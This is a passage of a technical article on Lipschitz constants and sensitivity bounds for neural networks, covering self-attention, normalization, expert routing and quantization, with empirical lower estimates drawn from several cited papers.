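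*Robustness in deep learning* (2022) defines lazy training as training in which the network's parameters change little from their starting values. Very wide networks can fit their training data this way because many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. This makes proofs easier because a simpler model that stays fixed during training can stand in for the network. Training is no longer lazy when the weights move far enough for the hidden layers to learn new features of the data, and without the fixed model the analysis generally becomes intractable.

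Experiments suggest that the exclusion matters. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), Khromov and Singh trained five fully connected ReLU networks of different depths, with 64 units per layer, on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. After training, both the upper bounds and the lower estimates rose with depth beyond two layers, roughly as a power law. The lower estimates didn't follow that trend at initialisation, and they attribute the difference to feature learning.

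The limited evidence on width from ordinary training is closer to the theorem. Jordan and Dimakis trained networks of increasing width on one synthetic dataset with two inputs, and the exact Lipschitz constant rose only slightly. The absolute errors of the faster methods kept growing with width, so their estimates made the constant appear to depend on width much more than it did.

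## What the bounds say about transformers

Multiplying layer constants gives an upper bound only if every layer has a finite constant, and the central layer of a transformer has no finite constant over its whole input space. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token enters a layer as a vector. In this section, a state is the whole sequence of vectors entering the layer under discussion. Distances are Euclidean over all coordinates of all tokens, unless a result uses another norm.

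### Why attention has no global constant

The central layer is dot-product self-attention, which mixes information between tokens. Given tokens x₁ to xₙ, one attention head with weight matrices Q, K and V works as follows.

1. For each pair of tokens, it computes a score, sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√k, where k is the number of coordinates in Qxᵢ.
2. For each token i, softmax turns the scores sᵢ₁ to sᵢₙ into positive weights Pᵢ₁ to Pᵢₙ that add up to 1.
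3. The output at position i is V(Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ), a weighted average of the tokens followed by a linear map.

A layer usually runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs linearly. Models that generate text use masked attention, in which the output for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓᵖ norm unless the weights are zero. This is because the attention scores multiply one token by another, so the larger the other tokens are, the faster a token's scores change when it moves.

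Three tokens with one coordinate each are enough to show this. Let the tokens be 0, R and −R, and let Q, K and V all equal 1. If the first token moves from 0 to x, its scores are x², xR and −xR, and its output is

f₁(x) = (x·exp(x²) + R·exp(xR) − R·exp(−xR)) / (exp(x²) + exp(xR) + exp(−xR)).

At x = 0, all three weights are 1/3, the output is 0, and the derivative is 1/3 + 2R²/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant L holds for every state.

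The output is a weighted average of the tokens, so it stays between −R and R. The slope is steep because the output crosses much of that range when the first token moves by only about 1/R. For R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises its output from 0 to about 57.5, and moving it to 0.05 raises it to about 99.3.

The general proof is similar. A token equal to zero gives equal weight to every token, and part of the Jacobian is then proportional to the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues show that adding constant terms to Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ doesn't help. They warn that a transformer may train unstably when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

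They also propose an attention layer that has a global Lipschitz constant for any fixed sequence length. It replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ, and requires Q = K. A distant token then gets almost no weight. With unit weights and the tokens 0, R and −R, the derivative that reached 6,667 stays below 1.65 for every R. But most transformers use the dot product, so their bounds require a limit on the size of the tokens.

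### A finite constant on a bounded domain

Like most common layers, dot-product attention is Lipschitz on any closed and bounded region, so the useful question is how large the constant gets. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that if every token has length at most R, one attention head has a Lipschitz constant of at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where A = KᵀQ/√k is the matrix that turns a pair of tokens into a score. For masked attention the theorem has n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, and the proof in the paper's appendix reaches n + 1 for unmasked attention too.

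The proof adds up three effects of a small perturbation on the output at position i:

- The average now runs over perturbed tokens, which changes it by at most the length of the whole perturbation.
- Token i has moved, so all its scores change. This shifts the average by at most ‖A‖R² times the distance that token i moved.
- The other tokens have moved, which also changes their scores with token i. This shifts the average by at most ‖A‖R² times a weighted average (a root mean square) of their movements.

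The factor R² appears because points in a ball of radius R have a variance of at most R². In Kim and colleagues' proof, the variance could be arbitrarily large.

With R fixed, the bound grows like √n, where n is the number of tokens, because many tokens can attend to the same one. If all n tokens put nearly all their attention weight on the first token, moving that token by 1 in the worst direction moves every output by about ‖V‖. Together, these n changes have a length of about √n·‖V‖.

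This growth does occur in the worst case. When V is the identity, Castin and colleagues construct states at which the Jacobian norm is at least √(n − 1)/2, provided n ≤ 1 + exp(2R²γ), where γ is computed from the eigenvalues of A. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, R²γ is in the hundreds or thousands, so the condition holds for any sequence that a computer could store. But at a state where all tokens are equal, the Jacobian norm is 1 for any n.

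There is also a bound that doesn't depend on n at all:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²).

One upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of self-attention holds for any sequence length n, but it grows exponentially with R², where R is the largest allowed token norm. It is about 2 × 10⁸⁹ when R = 10 and ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, where V is the value matrix and A is the scaled product of the key and query matrices. A second bound, which grows like √n, is smaller for every practical sequence length.

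Castin and colleagues then measured the Jacobian norm on real text. They ran extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news stories through the models and recorded the states entering selected attention layers. In two pretrained versions of BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the Jacobian norm grew roughly like n^(1/4). From 2 to 100 tokens, n^(1/4) grows by a factor of 2.7 and √n by a factor of 7.1. The experiment can therefore distinguish the two rates, but it is weak evidence for how the norm grows on the far longer texts that current models read.

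A pretrained GPT-2 didn't follow this pattern, and its Jacobian norm could grow faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed. The typical magnitude of the model's token vectors changed with the length of the text, so R and n varied together. Castin and colleagues attribute this to the learned vectors that mark each token's position. They conclude that the growth rate on real data is at least n^(1/4).

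The Jacobian norm did grow like √n at states built to make attention steep, such as those with one token at distance R from the origin and all the others at R/2 in the same direction. For BERT, this happened with tokens about as long as those from real text. For the random GPT-2, it required R = 100, while real text gave tokens of length 27.7. These states are possible inputs to an attention layer, but there may be no text that produces them.

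### What layer normalization contributes

The bounded-domain theorem is useful mainly when token lengths are bounded, and in most transformers a normalization layer bounds them. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's d coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. If all gains are 1 and all offsets are 0, every normalized token has length √d. In GPT-2, d = 768, so this length is about 27.7, which is what Castin and colleagues found in the model with random weights.

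The radius R therefore depends only on the gains and offsets, not on the text. Castin and colleagues point out that this is true whether a transformer normalizes just before each attention layer or after the previous one. A bound for the ball of radius R then covers every normalized state the layer can receive, including states that were never recorded.

Normalization can itself greatly magnify small changes, though. Dividing by the standard deviation √v, where v is the variance of a token's coordinates, multiplies small changes by 1/√v, which grows without limit as v approaches zero. Software usually divides by √(v + ε) instead, where ε is a small constant such as 10⁻⁵. The factor is then about 1 for a variance of 1 and about 10 for a variance of 0.01. When the coordinates are almost equal, it approaches 1/√ε, which is about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. A gain above 1 can increase it further.

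With ε = 0, normalization has no Lipschitz constant, because it can map two arbitrarily close tokens on opposite sides of the point where the variance vanishes to outputs 2√768, or about 55, apart. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, note that the official code of LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to be Lipschitz, sets ε to zero in one of its normalization steps, which may make a bound impossible.

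If ε is positive, normalization followed by attention has a finite global constant for each sequence length, but the proved bound is large. For d = 768, n = 100, ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1 and all gains equal to 1, the bound of Castin and colleagues is about 26,600 for attention alone. Including normalization multiplies the bound by 316, to about 8.4 million. Composing twelve such layers gives about 10⁸³, before counting any other part of the network.

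Multiplying layer constants often gives a loose bound, but normalization and attention can both be steep for the same token. Normalization is steepest at a token whose coordinates are almost equal, and it maps that token close to zero, where attention can also be steep. Suppose there are two other tokens, which normalization maps to opposite vectors of length √768, and A and V are identity matrices. The slope of attention is then 1/3 + 2·768/3, or about 512, and the slope of normalization followed by attention is about 162,000. Whether this matters for a given model depends on the variances of the tokens it produces.

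### Softmax and the pattern of attention

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the Lipschitz bound of 1/2 for softmax holds in every ℓᵖ norm. If softmax returns the weights p₁ to pₙ, its Jacobian has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2, and the columns give the same sums because the matrix is symmetric. The largest row sum is the Jacobian's ℓ∞ norm and the largest column sum is its ℓ1 norm, so both are at most 1/2. A standard inequality extends this bound to all the norms in between.

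Nair also shows that no smaller constant works. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, the slope is exactly 1/2 wherever one weight is 1/2. For Euclidean distance and more than two weights, the slope approaches 1/2 but never reaches it as two weights tend to 1/2 and the others tend to zero.

Language models come very close to this limit on ordinary text. Nair ran 100 prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, through GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. He recorded the attention scores, perturbed them slightly at random, and computed the difference ratios of softmax. The largest ratio was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, so the lower estimate for softmax nearly equals the upper bound.

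These measurements cover softmax alone and don't limit the slope of attention. In the example with tokens 0, R and −R, moving the first token by a small distance t changes its scores by 0, Rt and −Rt, a vector of length √2·Rt. Softmax changes the weights by at most half that length. Averaging the tokens with the changed weights can multiply the change by up to √2·R, the length of the vector (0, R, −R). This path therefore contributes a slope of at most R², and its true contribution is 2R²/3. Both values grow without limit as R increases, even though the slope of softmax never exceeds 1/2.

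The bound of Castin and colleagues treats softmax as if it were always at its worst, because it uses only the size of the tokens and the weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, also use the attention weights at the state in question. They prove that the Jacobian norm of one head at a state X is at most

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ μᵢ),

where X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights, and μᵢ is the Jacobian norm of softmax at the scores of token i. They also prove a simple upper bound on μᵢ. If a is the largest weight in row i and b the second largest, μᵢ is at most a(1 − a + b).

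| Attention weights of one token | Upper bound on μᵢ |
|---|---|
| 1/2 on each of two tokens | 0.5 |
| 0.99 on one token, 0.01 on another | 0.02 |
| Equal weight on 1,000 tokens | 0.001 |

Attention is therefore most sensitive when a token's attention weight is split equally between two tokens, and less sensitive when the weight is nearly all on one token or spread evenly over many.

The example with unit weights and tokens 0, R and −R allows a direct comparison:

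| Quantity | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm at the state (0, R, −R) | 67 | 6,667 |
| Bound of Yudin and colleagues at that state | 134 | 13,334 |
| Bound of Castin and colleagues for all states of radius R | 625 | 62,450 |

Yudin and colleagues' bound is twice the true value here, and Castin and colleagues' is about nine times it. On long sequences, Yudin and colleagues' bound could become the looser one, because it depends on ‖X‖², which can grow in proportion to n, while Castin and colleagues' bound grows like √n. Yudin and colleagues found their bound tighter in every head and layer of a large vision transformer run on sequences of 196 tokens, but they didn't test language models.

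The larger bound covers a whole ball of states, whereas the bound of Yudin and colleagues covers a single state. They note that continuity extends their bound to some neighbourhood of that state, but the neighbourhood can be tiny. With R = 100, when the first token moves from 0 to 0.2, it gives almost all its weight to the token at 100, and the derivative of its output falls from 6,667 to about 0.00002. A record that contained the flat state but not the steep one would be misleading in the same way as the six samples of the steep sigmoid.

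### Parts that jump

Some transformers contain operations that aren't continuous. A Lipschitz map is always continuous, since a tiny change in its input can't change its output much. A map with a jump therefore has no Lipschitz constant on any region that contains the jump, even if the region is bounded.

Expert routing is one such operation. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Top-k routing saves computation by sending the token only to the k highest-scoring experts. Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2, which Newhouse and colleagues cite, has a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion of them for each token.

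For example, a router might send a one-coordinate token x to one expert when x is positive and to a second expert otherwise. The first expert always returns 1 and the second always returns −1. Tokens at 0.001 and −0.001 are 0.002 apart, but their outputs are 2 apart, so the ratio of output distance to input distance is 1,000. Halving the distance between the tokens while keeping them on opposite sides of zero doubles the ratio, so it has no upper bound.

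Combining several experts makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose the router picks two of three experts and weights them by a softmax of their scores. If the scores are 1, 0 and 0, the first expert gets a weight of 0.73, and one of the other two gets 0.27. A tiny change in the token can determine which one. The output then jumps by 0.27 times the distance between those two experts' outputs.

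The derivative doesn't reveal the jump. At any state without a tie, the choice of experts stays the same in a small neighbourhood, so the Jacobian is that of an ordinary network made up of the chosen experts. An engineer can work out how large the neighbourhood is. If the router's scores are linear, with score w·x for an expert with weight vector w, the distance from token x to a tie between experts a and b is

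|(wₐ − w_b)·x| / ‖wₐ − w_b‖.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the routing of an input x can't change within a radius equal to the distance from x to the nearest point where a chosen and an unchosen expert have equal router scores. A local Lipschitz constant makes sense inside that radius. In a network with many layers, the perturbation has to stay within the corresponding radius at every router it reaches.

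Quantization produces many small jumps in place of a few large ones. It rounds each number to the nearest value on a grid, storing it at low precision to save memory and time. If the grid has spacing 0.1, two numbers 0.001 apart can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and come out 0.1 apart, a difference ratio of 100. Away from the boundaries the derivative is zero, so the Jacobian norm of the rounding step is useless for measuring sensitivity.

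A weaker condition does survive rounding. Each of the d coordinates moves by at most half the grid spacing h, so if q is the rounding step,

‖q(x) − q(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + √d·h.

If an L-Lipschitz map follows the rounding step, its outputs differ by at most L(‖x − y‖ + √d·h). This is close to the Lipschitz bound L‖x − y‖ when the inputs are much farther apart than √d·h. When they are closer than √d·h, most of the bound comes from rounding, so moving them even closer hardly lowers it.

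The gap between the ideal map and the rounded one affects even networks designed to be Lipschitz. Newhouse and colleagues use an 8-bit number format, with at most 256 distinct values, for the matrix multiplications in the linear layers of their larger transformers. Their Lipschitz bounds come from formulas for exact arithmetic, so the bounds apply to the ideal map and not directly to the rounded one that the hardware computes.

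### Training under an enforced bound

One can limit a transformer's Lipschitz constant during training instead of bounding it afterward. Newhouse and colleagues do this by changing the architecture and limiting the norms of the weight matrices after every training step.

They measure a token by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is its Euclidean length divided by √d, and measure a state by the RMS size of its largest token. They remove layer normalization and divide attention scores by the number of coordinates instead of its square root. If all queries, keys and values have RMS size at most 1, each score then lies between −1 and 1, and the attention step has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the queries, keys and values jointly.

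The other change is to residual connections, which ordinarily add a block's output to its input, computing x + block(x). Even if the block has constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, so 24 such connections could give 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues instead compute (1 − α)x + α·block(x), where α is one divided by the number of connections. If every block has constant 1, the whole chain also has constant 1, at any depth.

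They compose the bound for a whole transformer in two passes:

1. Starting from the embeddings, which have RMS size at most 1, they use the weight norms to bound the size of the activations at each layer. They need this because the constant of attention depends on the size of its inputs.
2. They then follow the Lipschitz bound through the network. If the bound so far is L and the next block has bound B, the new bound is (1 − α)L + αLB.

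A feed-forward block has two weight matrices with an activation function, GeLU, between them. For this block, the paper gives B as the product of the two weight norms divided by 1.1289. The division looks like a mistake, because 1.1289 is GeLU's maximum slope and the paper has already divided the function by that number to bring the maximum down to 1. B should therefore be the product of the two norms alone. If the paper's software uses the printed formula, the correct bounds are higher by at most 13 per cent for each feed-forward block. This is negligible for the largest bounds, but it could put the smallest ones slightly above the stated values.

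The results show a steep price for a small bound. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60 per cent accuracy in predicting the next token with a stated bound below 2. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that nobody may have tuned the baseline carefully. On internet text, with 145 million parameters, the price was much higher:

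| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (standard baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The last column gives the largest single activation value on a batch of 393,000 tokens. The model that matched the baseline's accuracy also needed four times as much training text.

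The bound reaches 10²⁶⁴ because the two passes compound each other. In a 12-layer network with one attention block and one feed-forward block per layer, and every weight norm at the limit of 16, each feed-forward block could multiply the size of the activations by about 10. The 11 feed-forward blocks before the last layer could alone multiply it by about 10¹¹. The slope of attention can grow with the square of its inputs' size, as in the example with tokens 0, R and −R, so the bound for the last attention block rises by a factor of about 10²². Multiplying the corresponding factors for all 12 layers gives about 10¹³⁴. The growth of activations in the attention blocks and the weight norms themselves add many more powers of ten.

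A bound this large doesn't show that the network is unstable, since a network whose true constant is 5 also satisfies it. The calculation assumes that every block enlarges the activations as much as its weights allow, but the largest activation on the test batch was only 160. The model also trained without the usual stabilizing measures, while the same architecture diverged when its weights had no limit. None of this proves that the true constant is small, because activations can stay below 160 and still change abruptly between two nearby inputs. The output of attention, for example, stays between −R and R while its slope grows like R².

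The bound also gives no usable guarantee. If a prediction can change only when the output changes by at least 1, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantees the same prediction only for input changes smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the guarantee covers no change that format can represent. For larger changes, the bound allows output differences far larger than any the network could produce.

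Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it sounds, because the RMS norm averages over coordinates, so a large change in a single coordinate can have a small RMS size. If the output is a list of scores for 50,000 possible tokens, a bound of 10 in this norm allows a single score to change by up to 10·√50,000 (about 2,236) times the RMS change in the input.

The size of the bound also means little without the size of the gaps between scores. Newhouse and colleagues, citing Béthune and co-authors, note that dividing any L-Lipschitz classifier's scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz. This changes neither the ranking of the scores nor the accuracy. Dividing the most accurate model's scores by 10²⁶⁴ would lower its bound to 1 and leave its accuracy at 39.5 per cent, but the gaps between its scores would shrink by the same factor, so its predictions would be no more robust to changes in the input.

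## Sensitivity measured at observed states

In this section, a state is an input to the network. An engineer with a record of states can measure how sharply a network's output changes around them, whatever layers the network contains. The engineer can compute the Jacobian norm at each state, or the ratio of the change in output to the change in input for each pair of states. Both methods give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant over any region that contains the states and their surroundings.

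### Computing the Jacobian norm

The Jacobian is often too large to write out for every state. The Jacobian of a classifier that turns a 224 × 224 colour image into 1,000 scores has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 150 million entries per image. Power iteration finds the norm of the Jacobian J without building the matrix. It uses two operations that automatic differentiation software provides, each of which takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. The first computes the Jacobian-vector product Jv, the rate at which the output changes when the state moves in direction v. The second computes the transposed product Jᵀu by backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients in training.

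1. Pick a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Jv. Its length is the current estimate of the norm.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu, and replace v with w divided by its length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Each round turns v towards the direction that J stretches most. If J = diag(3, 1) and v starts at (0.6, 0.8), the successive estimates are 1.97, 2.97 and 2.9996, and the true norm is 3. J can't stretch a vector of length 1 by more than the norm, so stopping early gives a value that is too low.

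### Comparing pairs

Difference ratios can be computed without derivatives. The engineer runs the network once on each state, then computes the ratio for every pair of states. With 4,000 states there are about 8 million pairs, but the network runs only 4,000 times.

A difference ratio measures the average slope along the segment between two states, so a short steep stretch has little effect on it. It also tests only one direction. The Jacobian norm covers every direction, but only at the state where it is computed. At the six points of the steep sigmoid, for example, the derivatives were almost zero while the largest difference ratio was 5. The Jacobian also misses the jumps that expert routing causes, but a difference ratio can detect a jump if the two states are on opposite sides of it.

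Khromov and Singh compare the two measurements in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. They trained a small ReLU network on MNIST1D, which has 4,000 training signals of 40 numbers each, in ten classes. They then took the largest value of each measurement over the training set:

| Passes over the training data | Largest Jacobian norm | Largest difference ratio |
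|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.369 | 0.165 |
| 1,000 | 1.336 | 0.865 |
| 10,000 | 9.928 | 6.361 |
| 50,000 | 19.390 | 8.840 |

The Jacobian norm gave the larger of the two lower estimates every time, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The table covers only one training run of one network, and the order can reverse, as it does for the sigmoid. Both values are valid lower estimates, so an engineer can compute both and keep the larger.

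### Lower and upper bounds during training

Khromov and Singh use the largest Jacobian norm on the training set as their lower estimate and the product bound as their upper bound. They tracked both while training MNIST1D networks with a single hidden layer, averaging over four runs.

| Width of the hidden layer | Growth of the lower estimate | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
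| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

Even the very wide network ended up far steeper than it began, so its starting weights are a poor guide to its final sensitivity. The networks were trained with cross-entropy, a loss that larger scores can keep reducing even after every label is right, which could explain some of the increase in steepness. But Khromov and Singh found a similar increase with squared error, which doesn't have this property.

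They write that the two bounds start at similar values and rapidly drift apart. The bounds' growth factors support this only for the absolute difference. At width 256, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower estimate was almost the same at the end as at the start. At width 65,536, the ratio fell to a quarter of its starting value, so the upper bound must have started at least four times as high as the lower estimate.

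The paper also argues that the Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to the number of training steps, but the proof has a gap. It shows that if each step changes the weights only slightly, the output difference between any two states can grow only by a limited amount, then divides that amount by the diameter of the data to get a slope. A Lipschitz constant requires dividing by the distance between the two states, which may be far smaller. If two states are 0.0001 apart and training moves their outputs by 0.01 each in opposite directions, the slope between them can increase by 200.

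For large networks, the two bounds are too far apart to give a useful estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh trained ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. They measured the Jacobian norm on only 200,000 of the photographs because they estimate that using all of them, for each saved version of the network, would take almost as much computation as training it. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

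The upper bound was also a poor guide to the trend. According to the power laws fitted to the last 30 of the 90 passes, the bound grew about 19-fold while the lower estimate grew about 22 per cent. For a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image, Khromov and Singh report only the lower estimate, because attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

### How close the lower estimate comes

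Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower estimate is more faithful to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the supremum of the Jacobian norm over the data distribution and its neighbourhood. Many arguments about observed states need something close to this constant, although Khromov and Singh don't say how large the neighbourhood is.

The clearest evidence comes from a network with only two inputs, where a grid can cover the whole domain. The data were 45 points in three overlapping classes, and the network had two hidden layers of 100 units. After it had learned to classify every point correctly, the results were:

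| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm at the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Largest Jacobian norm at a million points of the square domain | 144.2 |
| Product bound | 389.1 |

The maximum over the training points was only 6 per cent below the one from dense sampling. Dense sampling also gives a lower estimate, but probably a good one here. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece, so the grid misses the steepest piece only if that piece fits between grid points. A second grid, covering a square twice as wide, gave the same maximum.

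The network was steepest near its decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes. Because the classes overlapped and the network had to classify every point correctly, its boundaries ran close to training points. If the classes were far apart, the steepest region could be far from every recorded state. Khromov and Singh argue that boundaries also lie close to the data in realistic networks, since tiny changes to an input can change a classifier's prediction. That supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that the slope at the data is close to the slope at the boundary.

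A grid is impossible with more inputs, so they tested extra points instead. For the MNIST1D networks, they added the test set and a million weighted averages of pairs of signals. The largest Jacobian norm on this enlarged set was much closer to the lower estimate than to the upper bound.

The ImageNet test used ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. It took the 1,000 photographs with the highest Jacobian norms, averaged them in pairs, and measured the norm at each average. The distribution of norms shifted upwards from that of the original photographs by less than a factor of 2. The test covers only the midpoints of the segments between photographs, so it can miss higher norms elsewhere, whether on those segments or off them. A modest shift in the whole distribution also doesn't limit its maximum.

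The ResNet18 results also show how much the maximum depends on the number of states. Khromov and Singh drew random subsets of the ImageNet photographs and averaged the largest norm over 1,000 draws of each size:

| Photographs | Largest Jacobian norm, on average | Shortfall from the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 15.7% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 10.5% |
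| 400,000 | 262.2 | 5.9% |

The maximum over the full training set, calculated from these percentages, is about 279. Each doubling added 13 or 14 to the maximum, with little sign of levelling off, so a further million photographs would probably raise it above 279. The table measures the shortfalls against 279 and therefore understates them.

The tests support using the lower estimate to compare similar networks or to follow one network through training, but they don't establish how large its error is. A lower estimate could be a thousand times too small and still be closer to the true constant than an upper bound that may be 10⁴⁰ times too large. Where Jordan and Dimakis could compute the exact constant, the estimate from a thousand sampled gradients was at least a third too low. An error of that size hardly matters for following a trend, but it invalidates a robustness guarantee.

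The lower estimate also becomes less reliable when training minimizes it. In one experiment, Khromov and Singh added the largest Jacobian norm on the training set to the loss. Test error fell, while the product bound hardly changed. Such a network can become flat at the training states without becoming equally flat between them, so one would have to measure its sensitivity on states not used in training.

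### What changes the measured steepness

The measured value can vary greatly between networks trained for the same task. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In one set of runs, the largest Jacobian norm rose from 148 at width 5 to 756 at width 10, then fell to 172 at width 20 and 106 at width 40. The peak was close to the width at which the network has as many weights as there are training images. A network of that size can only just fit its training data, while a wider one can fit the same data smoothly. The error on test images followed a similar curve, a pattern known as double descent.

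Shuffling the labels had a similar effect. A network of fixed size at first became steeper as Khromov and Singh shuffled more of the labels, because it had to produce different outputs for similar images. Beyond some level of shuffling, it could no longer memorise the labels and became flatter.

Larger training sets also gave higher values on MNIST1D. Part of that increase could come from taking the maximum over more states, but the product bound, which doesn't depend on the states, rose too.

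Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the estimate for a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10. In the small network that Jordan and Dimakis followed, a similar penalty raised the exact Lipschitz constant. These results don't contradict each other because the networks differ, but the effect of weight decay on one network is therefore weak evidence about its effect on another.

### Means, percentiles and fitted slopes

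The Lipschitz constant depends on where the network is steepest, and the average slope can be low even when the steepest is very high. If the Jacobian norm is 1 at 9,999 states and 1,000 at one more, the mean is 1.1 and the 95th percentile is 1. This example is extreme, but Khromov and Singh found that Jacobian norms also had long upper tails in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which were fairly flat near most images and much steeper near a few. The steep places can't be reliably found from the network's errors either. In one such classifier, the correlation between the loss on an image and the Jacobian norm there was only 0.03.

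A 95th percentile of q means that 95 per cent of the sampled pairs satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with constant q. The other 5 per cent may violate it by any amount. This may be enough for an argument about a typical pair, but not for one that needs the inequality to hold at every step of a long process. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of satisfying it, the chance that 100 steps all do is about 0.6 per cent.

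A line fitted to output distance against input distance can be even more misleading. Suppose three pairs have these distances:

| Input distance | Output distance | Difference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

All three points lie exactly on a line with slope 0.1, but the Lipschitz constant is at least 10.1. The slope describes how output distance increases as the two inputs in a pair get farther apart. The large output difference between close inputs, which a Lipschitz constant is supposed to limit, appears in the line's intercept instead.

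These distinctions matter for Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, who use a Lipschitz assumption to justify a way of generating text. At each step, their method measures the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. It then explores more alternatives where the entropy is higher. The assumption concerns two candidate tokens i and j:

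|OPT(i) − OPT(j)| ≤ Λ · d(Pᵢ, Pⱼ).

Here OPT(i) is the highest total log-probability of any continuation after i, Pᵢ is the next-token distribution after i, and d is a distance between distributions. The inequality covers every pair of candidates, so a test would have to look at the largest ratio of its left side to d.

The assumption can fail for any finite Λ. Two tokens may lead to the same next-token distribution but to different distributions later on, so their best continuations differ in value. The distance d is then zero, but the left side is nonzero. Evans and colleagues compare their assumption to the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an approximate model, but the lemma requires the distributions to be close at every step, not only the next one.

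Evans and colleagues also tested how stable the entropy is by perturbing the embeddings of prompts to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model. They compared the change in entropy with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Small shifts in the distribution went with small changes in entropy, but this is evidence only about the perturbations they tried. They also claim a general bound, that the change in entropy is at most proportional to the square of the total variation distance. This bound is wrong. They cite Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance in terms of another measure of difference but not the reverse.

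A two-token distribution is enough to refute the claim. Moving its probabilities from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.79, 0.21) changes the entropy by 0.0136, and moving them half as far changes it by 0.0069. Halving the shift therefore roughly halves the change in entropy, whereas under a quadratic law the change would fall to a quarter.

Entropy isn't even Lipschitz in total variation distance. Moving from (1, 0) to (0.999, 0.001) changes the entropy by 7.9 times the distance, and replacing 0.001 with 0.000001 raises this ratio to 14.8. The ratio grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero. The decoding method can still work well despite the failed Lipschitz claim, because the entropy itself changes by only 0.008 in the first case and the method rounds to a whole number of alternatives.

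### Pairwise ratios in a fine-tuned language model

Measured ratios can also be valid but concern the wrong variable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) studies when a fine-tuned model stays close to a linear approximation of itself. Its theorems assume that the model's outputs on the training data, and their derivatives with respect to the weights, are Lipschitz functions of the weights in a ball around the pretrained weights.

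An experiment meant to support the assumption used RoBERTa base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. For each of ten distances from the pretrained weights, 100 models were generated by moving the trainable weights that far in random directions. The largest difference ratio over pairs of training examples was then computed for each model.

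| Pairs of examples | Ratio at the pretrained weights | Largest ratio at the greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0207 | 0.0211 |
| 100 | 0.0145 | 0.0147 |

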